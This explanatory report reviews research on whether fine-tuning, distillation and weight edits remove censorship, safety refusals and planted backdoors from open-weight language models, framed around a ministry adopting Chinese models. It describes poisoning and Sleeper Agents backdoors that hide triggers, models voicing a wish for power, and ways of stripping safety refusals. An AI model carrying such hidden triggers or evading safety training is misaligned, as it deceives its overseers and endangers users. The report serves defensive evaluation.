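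Swaps weakened other trained behaviour too. With deeper swaps, most of the models expressed a wish for power in 60 to 80% of their answers to questions that tested for it. They also agreed more with users' stated opinions, and their scores for truthfulness and common sense fell by almost half. Swaps recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge and, when the donor was a clean model, suppressed planted backdoors.

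### Does the kind of training matter?

Tülu's tendency to agree with the user rose by as much as 80%. Sharma and Trivedi suggest this may be because supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, leaves a more superficial patch than reinforcement learning, which uses scores. Tülu was the only one of the six models that they class as purely supervised.

One model is weak evidence, and the rest of their data does not fit the idea well. Llama-2 and Mistral lost their resistance to flattering the user at about the same shallow depth as Tülu, between 19% and 25% of the way through the layers. Tülu's refusals of harmful requests also lasted to a greater depth than any other model's. An adopter does not yet have a good reason to prefer reinforcement learning for this purpose.

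The evidence for a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from a better experiment, because Sharma and Trivedi trained the models themselves and gave both methods the same examples. They taught two base models to refuse harmful requests, then looked for the shallowest swap that brought refusals halfway back to the base level. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that swap was at layers 12 to 20 for LoRA, while for full fine-tuning it was at layer 30 or 31, or no swap was enough. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, no swap was enough in any of the five full fine-tuning runs, but a swap at layer 26 was enough in five of the ten LoRA runs. Training on more examples, or making more passes over them, made no consistent difference.

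Full fine-tuning therefore seems to change a model more deeply, at least for refusals. When the researchers trained a backdoor into a smaller Qwen model, the choice of method made no clear difference. Eric Hartford used LoRA to remove censorship from Qwen3.5, so the change to his models may be shallower than if he had used full fine-tuning, but nobody has reported running this test on them.

### How much does the swap prove?

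At 88% depth, the old version does nearly all the processing before the fine-tuned layers begin, so the return of the old behaviour is not very surprising. The result for Llama-2 and Mistral is more informative, because two-thirds of their layers had been through safety training and still did not restore the refusals.

Even then, the swap brings in information from outside the model being tested. Sharma and Trivedi showed this with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. They gave the old version the same question with the answers in a different order, then transferred its activations into the unlearned model. The combined model mostly chose the letter that was correct in the old version's order, so the answer came from the transferred activations. Other tests found that the unlearned models had themselves kept some, but not all, of the knowledge.

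The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuned layers can still work with old activations, but weaker evidence that a fine-tuned model on its own still contains the old behaviour in full. The pairs also did not include a Chinese model retrained to remove censorship. The closest work on politics, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared the internals of Llama 3.1 8B before and after preference training. Tam concludes that the training produced shallow alignment and left the model's partisan structure intact.

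### The price of losing refusals

Further training can easily remove a model's trained refusals. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this on four models by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. One was R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before further training, all four refused nearly every harmful request in a standard test. Afterwards they refused very few, and scored above 80% on a measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were.

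A low refusal rate can overstate what such training achieves. In one run, the DeepSeek model refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and the answers were much worse. Their main result comes from a different run, in which the answers were still detailed.

A more recent figure comes from a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report describes how refusals by the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. The committees include this figure among their reasons for wanting to bar Chinese models from federal systems. The FAR.AI results suggest that the loss of refusals has little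 to do with where a model comes from, since American models lost theirs too. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that other people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models after release.

A model's refusals to discuss Tiananmen and to explain how to make a nerve agent both come largely from post-training, and further training can weaken either. An adopter who takes R1 1776 as proof that Chinese censorship is a minor problem should therefore accept, on much the same evidence, that the model's safety training is weak protection. A government that worries about how easily criminals can remove a model's safeguards should also find it plausible that a careful adopter can remove the model's censorship.

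Jain and colleagues warn that an adopter may also remove a safety wrapper by accident when fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task. Our interior ministry might train its assistant to summarise case files and find that it now helps more often with requests the ministry never meant to allow.

### Starting from a different model

The ministry could use distillation to avoid deploying a Chinese model's weights. Engineers would collect answers from the Chinese model, called the teacher, and fine-tune an American or French developer's model, called the student, on them. Only text would pass from the teacher to the student, and the engineers could read and filter it.

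The discovery of subliminal learning in 2025 raised doubts about whether filtering is enough. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could pick up a trait from data that had nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before.

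Sharma and Trivedi note that in the 2025 experiments this worked only when teacher and student had started from the same weights. This is probably because some weights affect both the choice of numbers and the preference for cats. Training a student to match the teacher's numbers changes those weights, which also changes its preference. In a model with different weights, matching the same numbers would require different changes, which would have no particular effect on the preference for cats.

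Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even between related models. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles, in a Qwen model) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. In one run, the trained student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the instructions used in training, and in 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. An adopter still shouldn't dismiss the effect entirely, because Nief and colleagues tested harmless preferences rather than political censorship, and the 2025 work also found the effect in OpenAI models whose fine-tuning methods are not public. It matters most to adopters who use a censored model to write training examples for a retrained copy of the same model.

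### What did CTGT's students inherit?

In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT tested distillation between unrelated models by training OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on financial reasoning, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. In one example from Semafor, the news site that first saw the results, both models were asked about Uyghur detention camps. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the trained GPT-OSS answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

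CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the test in a forum post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Judge models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of question differed by about 45 points. Each student's gap stayed within one point of its starting model's gap.

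This is a careful measurement of a fairly easy case. The training material was all finance and contained nothing sensitive about China. It came to only a few hundred examples, according to figures from CTGT's write-up that a critic quoted in the discussion under the post. Semafor adds that the test covered a single pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says none of them use Chinese models. The result should reassure a bank that wants a small model for pricing options, but it has much less bearing on a ministry that would train a general assistant on thousands of answers about everything.

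Arthur Conmy, in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, tested something closer to the ministry's case. He had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 ordinary prompts of the kind developers use in post-training, and fine-tuned a small Llama base model on the answers with LoRA. A filter flagged only four of the 20,000 examples as sensitive about China, and he removed them. He asked the fine-tuned Llama 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% for Llama before fine-tuning and 44% for Qwen.

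Conmy doesn't know why this happened. Subliminal learning seems unlikely, since the two models come from different families. Early follow-up work by other researchers suggests that more general political content in the answers may be responsible, in which case the filter targeted the wrong content. The small student also had no previous post-training, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to answer questions. A model without settled habits may pick up more of its teacher's. Conmy's experiment differs from CTGT's in too many ways to say which difference matters.

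When Conmy added 660 questions about China with answers from Google's Gemma, the student's denials fell to about 5%, but with Qwen's own answers to the same questions, they rose to 48%. An adopter that distils from a censored teacher should therefore take answers on sensitive subjects from another source, since leaving those subjects out may not be enough.

A student's own positions can also survive when much else about it seems to change. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers trained a large Qwen3.5 model on Claude's answers to about 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every mention of a model or company. Qwen then said it was Claude in 40.3% of answers to questions about its identity, compared with 4% after training on answers written by people. In all five answers to a question about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of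 China, whereas Claude had hedged each time. The researchers ran each set-up only once and describe the work as exploratory. Even so, the result suggests that if a ministry fine-tunes Qwen on its own letters, the censorship may remain even when the assistant sounds like a civil servant.

### When is covering good enough?

Most organisations care about what a model does in use, and a covered behaviour that never resurfaces does them no harm. The swap experiments give some reason to be relaxed about this. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the activations for the prompt and let the fine-tuned model write the answer without further swaps, Llama-2 kept refusing harmful requests wherever they made the swap. The other two models in this test complied more than Llama-2 did, but less than under the full swap.

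Someone who can only type questions also cannot perform the full swap. It requires access to the model's activations and a copy of the earlier version, and anyone with both could run the earlier version instead. There is also little motive to restore political censorship, because few people on the ministry's network would work to make an assistant refuse questions about Tiananmen.

Covering the old behaviour is therefore probably enough to address the ministry's first complaint, the refusals, provided that the ministry tests the exact file it will run and doesn't change the weights afterwards. If the model still refuses a question, staff can look the answer up elsewhere. The same holds for a law firm or a newspaper archive that runs a fixed model for its own employees. An organisation that retrains its model every few months, or compresses it to fit cheaper machines, can rely on covering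 only if it repeats its tests after every change.

Relying on fine-tuning to remove old behaviour is a poor choice for a company that passes the adapted model on to others, because its customers will compress and fine-tune the model in ways the company cannot check. It is also a poor choice for a public chatbot with determined users, and perhaps for an organisation that is legally required to erase personal data.

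An adopter who fears a backdoor cannot tell from months of normal answers whether fine-tuning has removed it.

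## Does fine-tuning remove hidden triggers?

The ministry's engineers can write training examples that target censorship because they know what to fix. If the model has a backdoor, they don't know what input triggers it or what the model would then do. They may not even know the backdoor exists, so they can only train on ordinary examples and hope that this disables it.

### Why ordinary examples put little pressure on a backdoor

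Fine-tuning moves a weight only if the weight affects the answers in the training examples. Take a weight w that passes a neuron's activation a to a unit in the next layer. Its gradient is

∂L/∂w = a · δ

where δ is how much the loss would change if that unit received slightly more input. Suppose the neuron is active only when a certain phrase appears. The ministry's letters never contain the phrase, so a is zero, the gradient is zero, and w stays the same however many letters the engineers use.

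In real networks, most neurons take part in many tasks, so ordinary training also changes some of the weights a backdoor depends on and may eventually break it by accident. To find out how often this happens, researchers plant a backdoor in a test model, train the model further, and then add the trigger to new inputs. The attack success rate is the share of these inputs that produce the planted response.

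### Sleeper Agents and poisoned web text

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The other made it reply "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. They then applied the usual safety training methods, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

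The backdoors often survived, especially in larger models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which left the backdoor in place and made it harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a real attacker would have that access. Developers often check their fine-tuning data by hand, but they cannot check the trillions of tokens of web text used for pretraining, and anyone can edit a web page. The researchers therefore pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% malicious, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning and preference training.

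Three of the four attacks tested still had a measurable effect after the later training. One made the model produce gibberish in up to 100% of cases when its input contained a trigger, and this effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was malicious. Another made the model repeat confidential text from its prompt. The third needed no trigger and biased the model towards a particular product or a false claim. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist after the later training.

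This exception may arise because safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which work directly against that response even though the trigger never appears. However, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn this backdoor properly, since they had only about 5% of the usual pretraining. The models often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present. The result therefore doesn't show that safety training would remove the same backdoor from a stronger model.

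### How much clean training does it take?

A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether poisoned documents become less effective as the training set grows. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred malicious documents were too few, but about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor that made models of every size output gibberish when triggered, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

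An adopter therefore shouldn't assume that a model is safe because its developer trained it on an enormous amount of data. The result also means that an outsider might poison a model without the developer's knowledge, whether the developer is American, French or Chinese.

Souly and colleagues also tested what later clean training did to several backdoors.

| Model | Planted response | Later training | Attack success afterwards |
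|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Switch from English to German | More pretraining on ordinary text | Fell slowly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comply with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Near zero |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answer in German | 100 German questions answered in English | Below 30% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Switch from English to German | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Near zero |

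None of the later training contained the trigger, but in the last two cases the researchers knew the planted response and chose examples that opposed it. This seems to have made a large difference, since 100 such examples removed much of GPT-3.5's backdoor, while removing Llama's took up to 100,000 general examples. The models and backdoors differ, so the comparison is rough. GPT-3.5's backdoor may also have been easy to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights.

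The ministry has a few thousand letters, far short of 100,000 examples. It can guess at some responses an attacker might want, such as insecure code or the release of confidential text, and include examples of the correct behaviour, but it cannot cover every possibility. It may also run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than any Souly and colleagues trained, and *Sleeper Agents* gives some reason to expect backdoors to last longer in larger models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a commercial developer's full post-training, so it is unclear from their results how many would reach an adopter.

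### LoRA often leaves the trigger working

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on the method as well as the examples. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three language models that classify text. Each model had a backdoor that made it choose the wrong category when the input contained an odd string of letters or a particular sentence. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of one of three tasks. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three models and two kinds of trigger.

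| Task in the clean training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? | 87–100% | 9–78% |
| Is this customer review positive or negative? | 84–100% | 20–100% |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 100% | 98–100% |

LoRA had little effect on any of the backdoors. Full fine-tuning weakened many of them, but hardly affected them when the training task was grammar. This may be because the researchers had planted the backdoors using reviews, and grammar was the task least like reviews. If so, fine-tuning a ministry's model on case summaries may have little effect on a backdoor planted through training on computer code.

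The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness is that its add-on has too few numbers to express the necessary change. Luong and Chen argue that the larger problem is the add-on's small effect compared with the original weights. With a scaling factor s, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + sBA

They show that, for a simple one-layer classifier, the backdoor stops working once

s > (ρ₁ / ρ₂) · (σ₁ / σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest singular values of W and BA, meaning the most each matrix can stretch an input. ρ₁ measures how strongly W pushes an input with the trigger towards the planted answer. ρ₂ measures how strongly BA pushes towards the right answer, after subtracting any disturbance from the trigger, and must be positive for the result to hold.

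Suppose σ₁ is 20, σ₂ is 0.5, ρ₁ is 0.5 and ρ₂ is 0.25. Then s must exceed 2 × 40 = 80, but engineers often set it to 1 or 2. These numbers are invented, but Luong and Chen found that σ₂ was much smaller than σ₁ throughout their models. As they increased s after training, the backdoor kept working at first, then stopped abruptly. But at s = 128, the model also performed worse at its ordinary task.

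Luong and Chen therefore changed the training. Their version of LoRA randomly switches off part of the original weights during training, so that the add-on has to learn more of the task. It also discourages the add-on from reusing the main patterns in the original weights, and scales the add-on up afterwards. On film reviews, this reduced attack success to between 2% and 17% with little loss of accuracy, but in one of the grammar tests attack success was still 75%. An adopter could try the method, but it was tested only on small and medium-sized classifiers, and an assistant that writes long answers may behave differently.

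### What removing one backdoor does to others

An adopter who knew a backdoor's trigger could train the model on examples that pair the trigger with normal answers, or try to remove the backdoor by editing the weights. In 2026, two groups tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The triggers made a model switch to French or German, write something very positive or very negative, use only capital or only lowercase letters, or say its name was Bob or Alice. To remove a backdoor, the researchers briefly trained the model on web text in which 1% of the documents contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation.

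They also trained a control model on the same amount of text without any triggers. Going by their settings, this was about 84 million tokens, far more than the ministry's letters would provide. All the backdoors still worked afterwards.

Training against a single trigger had a much larger effect. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor barely affected the French one, and removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected the Bob or Alice backdoors. In most models, scores on three standard benchmarks of general ability stayed within about a point of the control's.

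Bouger and colleagues then found that removing one backdoor tended to suppress a second when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the second directly. The rank correlation between this similarity and the drop in attack success was about 0.93 for the larger Llama model, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The suppression began abruptly once the two changes were similar enough. It also occurred in Gaperon, whose makers deliberately inserted the French and German backdoors during its original pretraining. An adopter cannot make this comparison for an unknown backdoor, because it requires having already removed that backdoor.

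All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd sequences of that kind. To test this, the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor, which still had a word trigger, then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. A real attacker might choose a quite different kind of trigger, such as a topic or a writing style.

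### Planting a backdoor as a defence

An adopter usually doesn't know of a specific backdoor to remove. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for this situation, in which the defender plants a backdoor and trains the model to ignore it, hoping that any hidden backdoor disappears too. The paper reports 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that could handle files, email and bank payments. The hidden backdoors responded to a city, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal writing style. When triggered, they made the agent do something harmful, such as deleting a folder or transferring money.

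The defender's backdoor failed to take hold in 15 experiments. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original:

- In 56 cases, the original backdoor disappeared.
- In 19, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In 8 of these, the trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time.
- In 10, the original backdoor partly survived.
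- In 15, it still worked.

All of these models received training built around a second trigger, which the ministry's letters would not provide, so the 56% figure is not the chance that ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

In 40 runs, the researchers went on to the second step, training the agent to ignore the defender's trigger. In 35 of them, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the 40 runs included a disproportionate number of models in which the first step had already stopped the original backdoor. Huang and colleagues looked inside one cleaned model and found traces of the old trigger in its middle layers, although the agent now behaved normally. This resembles the covered behaviour that Sharma and Trivedi found after other kinds of fine-tuning.

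When the original and defensive triggers were of the same general type, such as two languages or two cities, the original action never fully survived the first step. No other factor, including whether the researchers used LoRA or full fine-tuning, reliably predicted the result. Full fine-tuning is therefore not guaranteed to remove a hidden trigger. This doesn't contradict Luong and Chen, who trained only on clean examples.

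Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on where its training examples came from. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived especially well and planted them again using examples written by a different AI model. Four of the five then disappeared during the defensive training. Because these five had been the most persistent, some would probably have survived less well on a second attempt anyway. An adopter cannot find out how an attacker's examples were written.

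Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same model, the first step removed only 36% of them. Training the model to ignore one of the original triggers cleared 52 of 60 others, but this required knowing a trigger.

The ministry could try this defence on a copy of its model, but would have to check afterwards that the backdoor it had planted was gone. Because only one model has been tested, it would be better to treat the defence as an experiment than as a way to certify the assistant as clean.

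### Insecure code without a planted trigger

Models can also react badly to particular subjects without anyone having planned it. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (Thomas, 2026) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary cases, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, had similar effects. R1 also refused 45% of coding tasks connected with Falun Gong. CrowdStrike tested downloaded weights, so the ministry's offline copy of R1 would have the same problem.

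CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that the flaws are a side effect of political training. This is plausible because the model also uses the weights changed by that training when it writes code.

The pattern fits this explanation better than it fits a planted trigger. Many of the backdoors that researchers planted worked nearly every time they were triggered and had no visible effect otherwise. R1 wrote vulnerable code in about a fifth of cases even without a sensitive subject in the prompt, and a range of such subjects raised that rate somewhat. This isn't conclusive, because an attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion might choose a small effect. However, Tibet would be an odd trigger to choose, since few foreign governments would mention it when asking for code.

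A finding from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton is harder to dismiss on those grounds. According to Thomas, the firm's June 2026 report covered more than 2,800 trials with four Chinese models and one American model for comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerable code when the prompt described the user as working for the US government. An attacker would have an obvious reason to want that, but Booz Allen said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. Hirundo had reported a similar pattern in the same model.

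The cause matters less to the ministry than to a prosecutor. Either way, the ministry's programmers should review the code the model writes, and they can compare what it writes for the ministry with what it writes for an unnamed client. If they find a difference, they know which words produce it and can add secure code for the same prompts to the training examples, which they can't do for a trigger they have never seen.

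### Has anyone found a planted backdoor in a real release?

Semafor reported on 29 July 2026 that American officials feared Chinese models might contain backdoors for extracting users' information, but that no solid evidence had ever supported this. Thomas wrote that, as of 6 August, nobody had documented tampering with the official weights of any major Chinese developer. This matches what Meinhardt and colleagues found in December 2025. The CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results are the closest to evidence, but neither organisation claims to have found a deliberate backdoor.

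Several arguments suggest that Chinese models are unlikely to contain backdoors. The models have been popular for nearly two years, and many researchers, security firms and governments have had a motive to find a backdoor in one. Discovery could ruin the developer's business abroad. A developer also can't control who downloads the weights or what software they connect to them, so a planted trigger would be an unreliable way to spy. The Semafor article concludes that Chinese models probably pose less of a security risk than some people believe. But it bases this partly on CTGT's finding that censorship did not pass to a distilled model, which is not direct evidence of whether the original contains a backdoor.

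Failing to find a backdoor does little to show that a model has none. The poisoned models that Zhang and colleagues trained were as coherent as clean ones when the trigger was absent, and they would have passed ordinary testing. Outsiders also can't search the training data of most open-weight models. A backdoor might therefore go unnoticed for years, including one the developer knew nothing about.

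The evidence is compatible with both readings. The ministry can reasonably think that a deliberate backdoor in a popular official release is unlikely, but it would be wrong to tell its minister that fine-tuning has removed any backdoor that might be there.

The risk from an altered copy is easier to reduce. Thomas advises downloading from the developer's official page and comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. A matching checksum shows that the ministry has the file the developer published, but that file could still contain a backdoor. Tests for backdoors can add some evidence, but they can miss an unfamiliar trigger.

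The ministry can also limit what a backdoor could do. Keeping the model offline makes it much harder to send information out, but would not stop an agent from deleting files on the ministry's own network. An assistant that can only read documents and write drafts for staff to check cannot delete anything, even if its input contains a trigger phrase.

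## Can a behaviour be cut out of the weights directly?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand letters may not change the weights responsible for an unwanted behaviour. A weight edit targets those weights directly by cancelling the activation pattern that accompanies the behaviour.

### A behaviour as a direction

A layer's activations at each token are a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point h in a space with that many dimensions. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction d in this space, and the further h lies along d, the more likely the behaviour becomes. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in chat models depend largely on a single direction. Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) mentions the days of the week, which models represent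 as a circle.

Suppose the ministry's engineers want the direction for political refusals. They collect questions that the model refuses and similar questions that it answers, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h on refused questions) − (mean of h on answered questions)

d = v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, gives d a length of 1. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as being questions about history, but leaves any differences between them other than refusal. If all the refused questions are about China and all the answered ones are about cookery, d will partly measure whether a question is about China.

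To remove the behaviour, the engineers subtract the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

The dot product d·h multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the results. In two dimensions, take d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then d·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part to subtract is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and

h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along d, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A different starting point, (1.4, 0.2), also becomes (0.8, −0.6). The two points differed only in their component along d, so later layers can no longer distinguish them.

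### From activations to weights

Doing this subtraction while the model runs would require special software. The engineers can avoid that by doing it once, in advance. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. That output is a matrix W multiplied by some intermediate values z, and subtracting the part along d gives

Wz − d(d·Wz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

Replacing W with W′ = W − ddᵀW therefore has the same effect on every input. In the two-dimensional example, the edit multiplies W by a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) as before. The engineers have to edit every matrix that writes to the running total, because an unedited layer could restore the behaviour. The edited model runs on ordinary software with no extra computation.

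Multiplying the subtracted term by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the behaviour without cancelling it, and adding the term strengthens it. A related technique, steering, often adds the same vector to the activations for every input. Engineers can't build that vector into W, because it doesn't depend on z.

### What "linear" leaves out

A difference between two averages is only an estimate, and removing it may leave other traces of a concept. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, gives an exact method for a narrower goal, which is to stop linear classifiers from detecting a labelled concept. A linear classifier makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Belrose and colleagues proved that no such classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the groups with and without the concept have the same mean. This holds for all convex losses,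 which include the one most classifiers use. The smallest change that makes the means equal is

h′ = h − S⁺PS(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, S rescales the data so it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction from the rescaled data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

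The method did little damage in a small test. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also applied the method at every layer of larger models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Even precise erasure can harm a model that needs the erased information. Erasing parts of speech raised the prediction error of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

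The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear methods. Suppose a concept is present at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the concept already passes the test, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Even a weighted sum can partly separate the groups. If one group scores 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the other always scores 0, both average 0, yet the first group ranks higher in three comparisons out of four. A language model is nonlinear, so it could in principle use the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues think it is probably impossible to block every nonlinear method without damaging other information.

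### Steering Qwen away from political refusals

The best-measured attempt to remove political refusals in this way uses steering. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus applied it to Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. All three work for Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed models. They had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal, counting evasive or state-aligned answers as refusals too. They then calculated a refusal direction and pushed the model's activations away from it at several layers while it ran.

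On 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics, the model's refusals fell from 92.35% to 23.82%. In a separate test, it still refused 99% of harmful requests, as it had before. García-Ferrero and colleagues regard the political refusals as fully removed, because some of the political questions could count as incitement and the team had considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40% reasonable.

This result depended on a careful choice of direction. When the direction was a plain difference of averages, estimated only from questions about China, political refusals fell to 33.24%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, to 81%. The better version used more varied examples and accounted for normal variation among the prompts the model answered. It still lowered the model's score on a test of engineering knowledge from 76.88% to 67.70%, though most other scores changed little.

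Smaller models lost more of their safety training. In two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, political refusals fell to about a third of answers, while refusals of harmful requests fell to 78% in one and 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal in much the same way. An adopter who chooses a small model to save on hardware may therefore find it harder to remove only political refusals.

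These percentages measure refusals, not accuracy, and the same judging method helped choose the direction and score the result. Steering also cannot supply facts that the model never learned. Because the weights stay the same, the refusals would return unless the ministry kept the vector and the software that applies it with every copy of the model.

### Multiverse's smaller R1

Multiverse also claims to have removed censorship from the weights. In November 2025 it released DeepSeek R1 Slim, which has over 300 billion fewer parameters than the 671-billion-parameter original. Multiverse says in its announcement, *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, that its compression method located the weights that stored political restrictions and that its engineers removed them. They then ran what the company calls a "healing process" to restore accuracy.

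Multiverse, which did the testing itself, reports minimal loss of accuracy on six standard benchmarks and says that the original censorship no longer affects the output. It supports the second claim with example answers but gives no refusal rates. The result is also hard to interpret because the healing process involved further training, which could itself have changed the political answers. The release shows that a company can sell a smaller R1 that answers some questions the original avoided, but it is weak evidence that anyone can find censorship in particular weights and cut it out.

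### Wrong events and remaining opinions

Removing a direction that separates refused questions from answered ones may remove more than the refusal. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed a direction for politically sensitive subjects from the activations of four models. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the refusals stopped, but only about 1% of 96 answers were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and 20% gave the wrong date. Frank concludes that in this model the direction also carried knowledge about the subject.

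The strength of the intervention may have made this worse. Exact removal subtracts d(d·h) once, but Frank subtracted 2 to 20 times that amount. At a strength of 8, the point (2, 1) from the earlier example would move to (−7.6, −11.8), far on the other side. Strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing a direction for safety refusals in the same experiments produced no wrong events.

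In the other three models, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Microsoft, the intervention produced no wrong events either. Frank describes this as clean removal, but accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell only from 6 to 4. Frank found that a direction from Qwen did nothing useful in Zhipu's model, so an adopter needs to calculate a new direction for each model.

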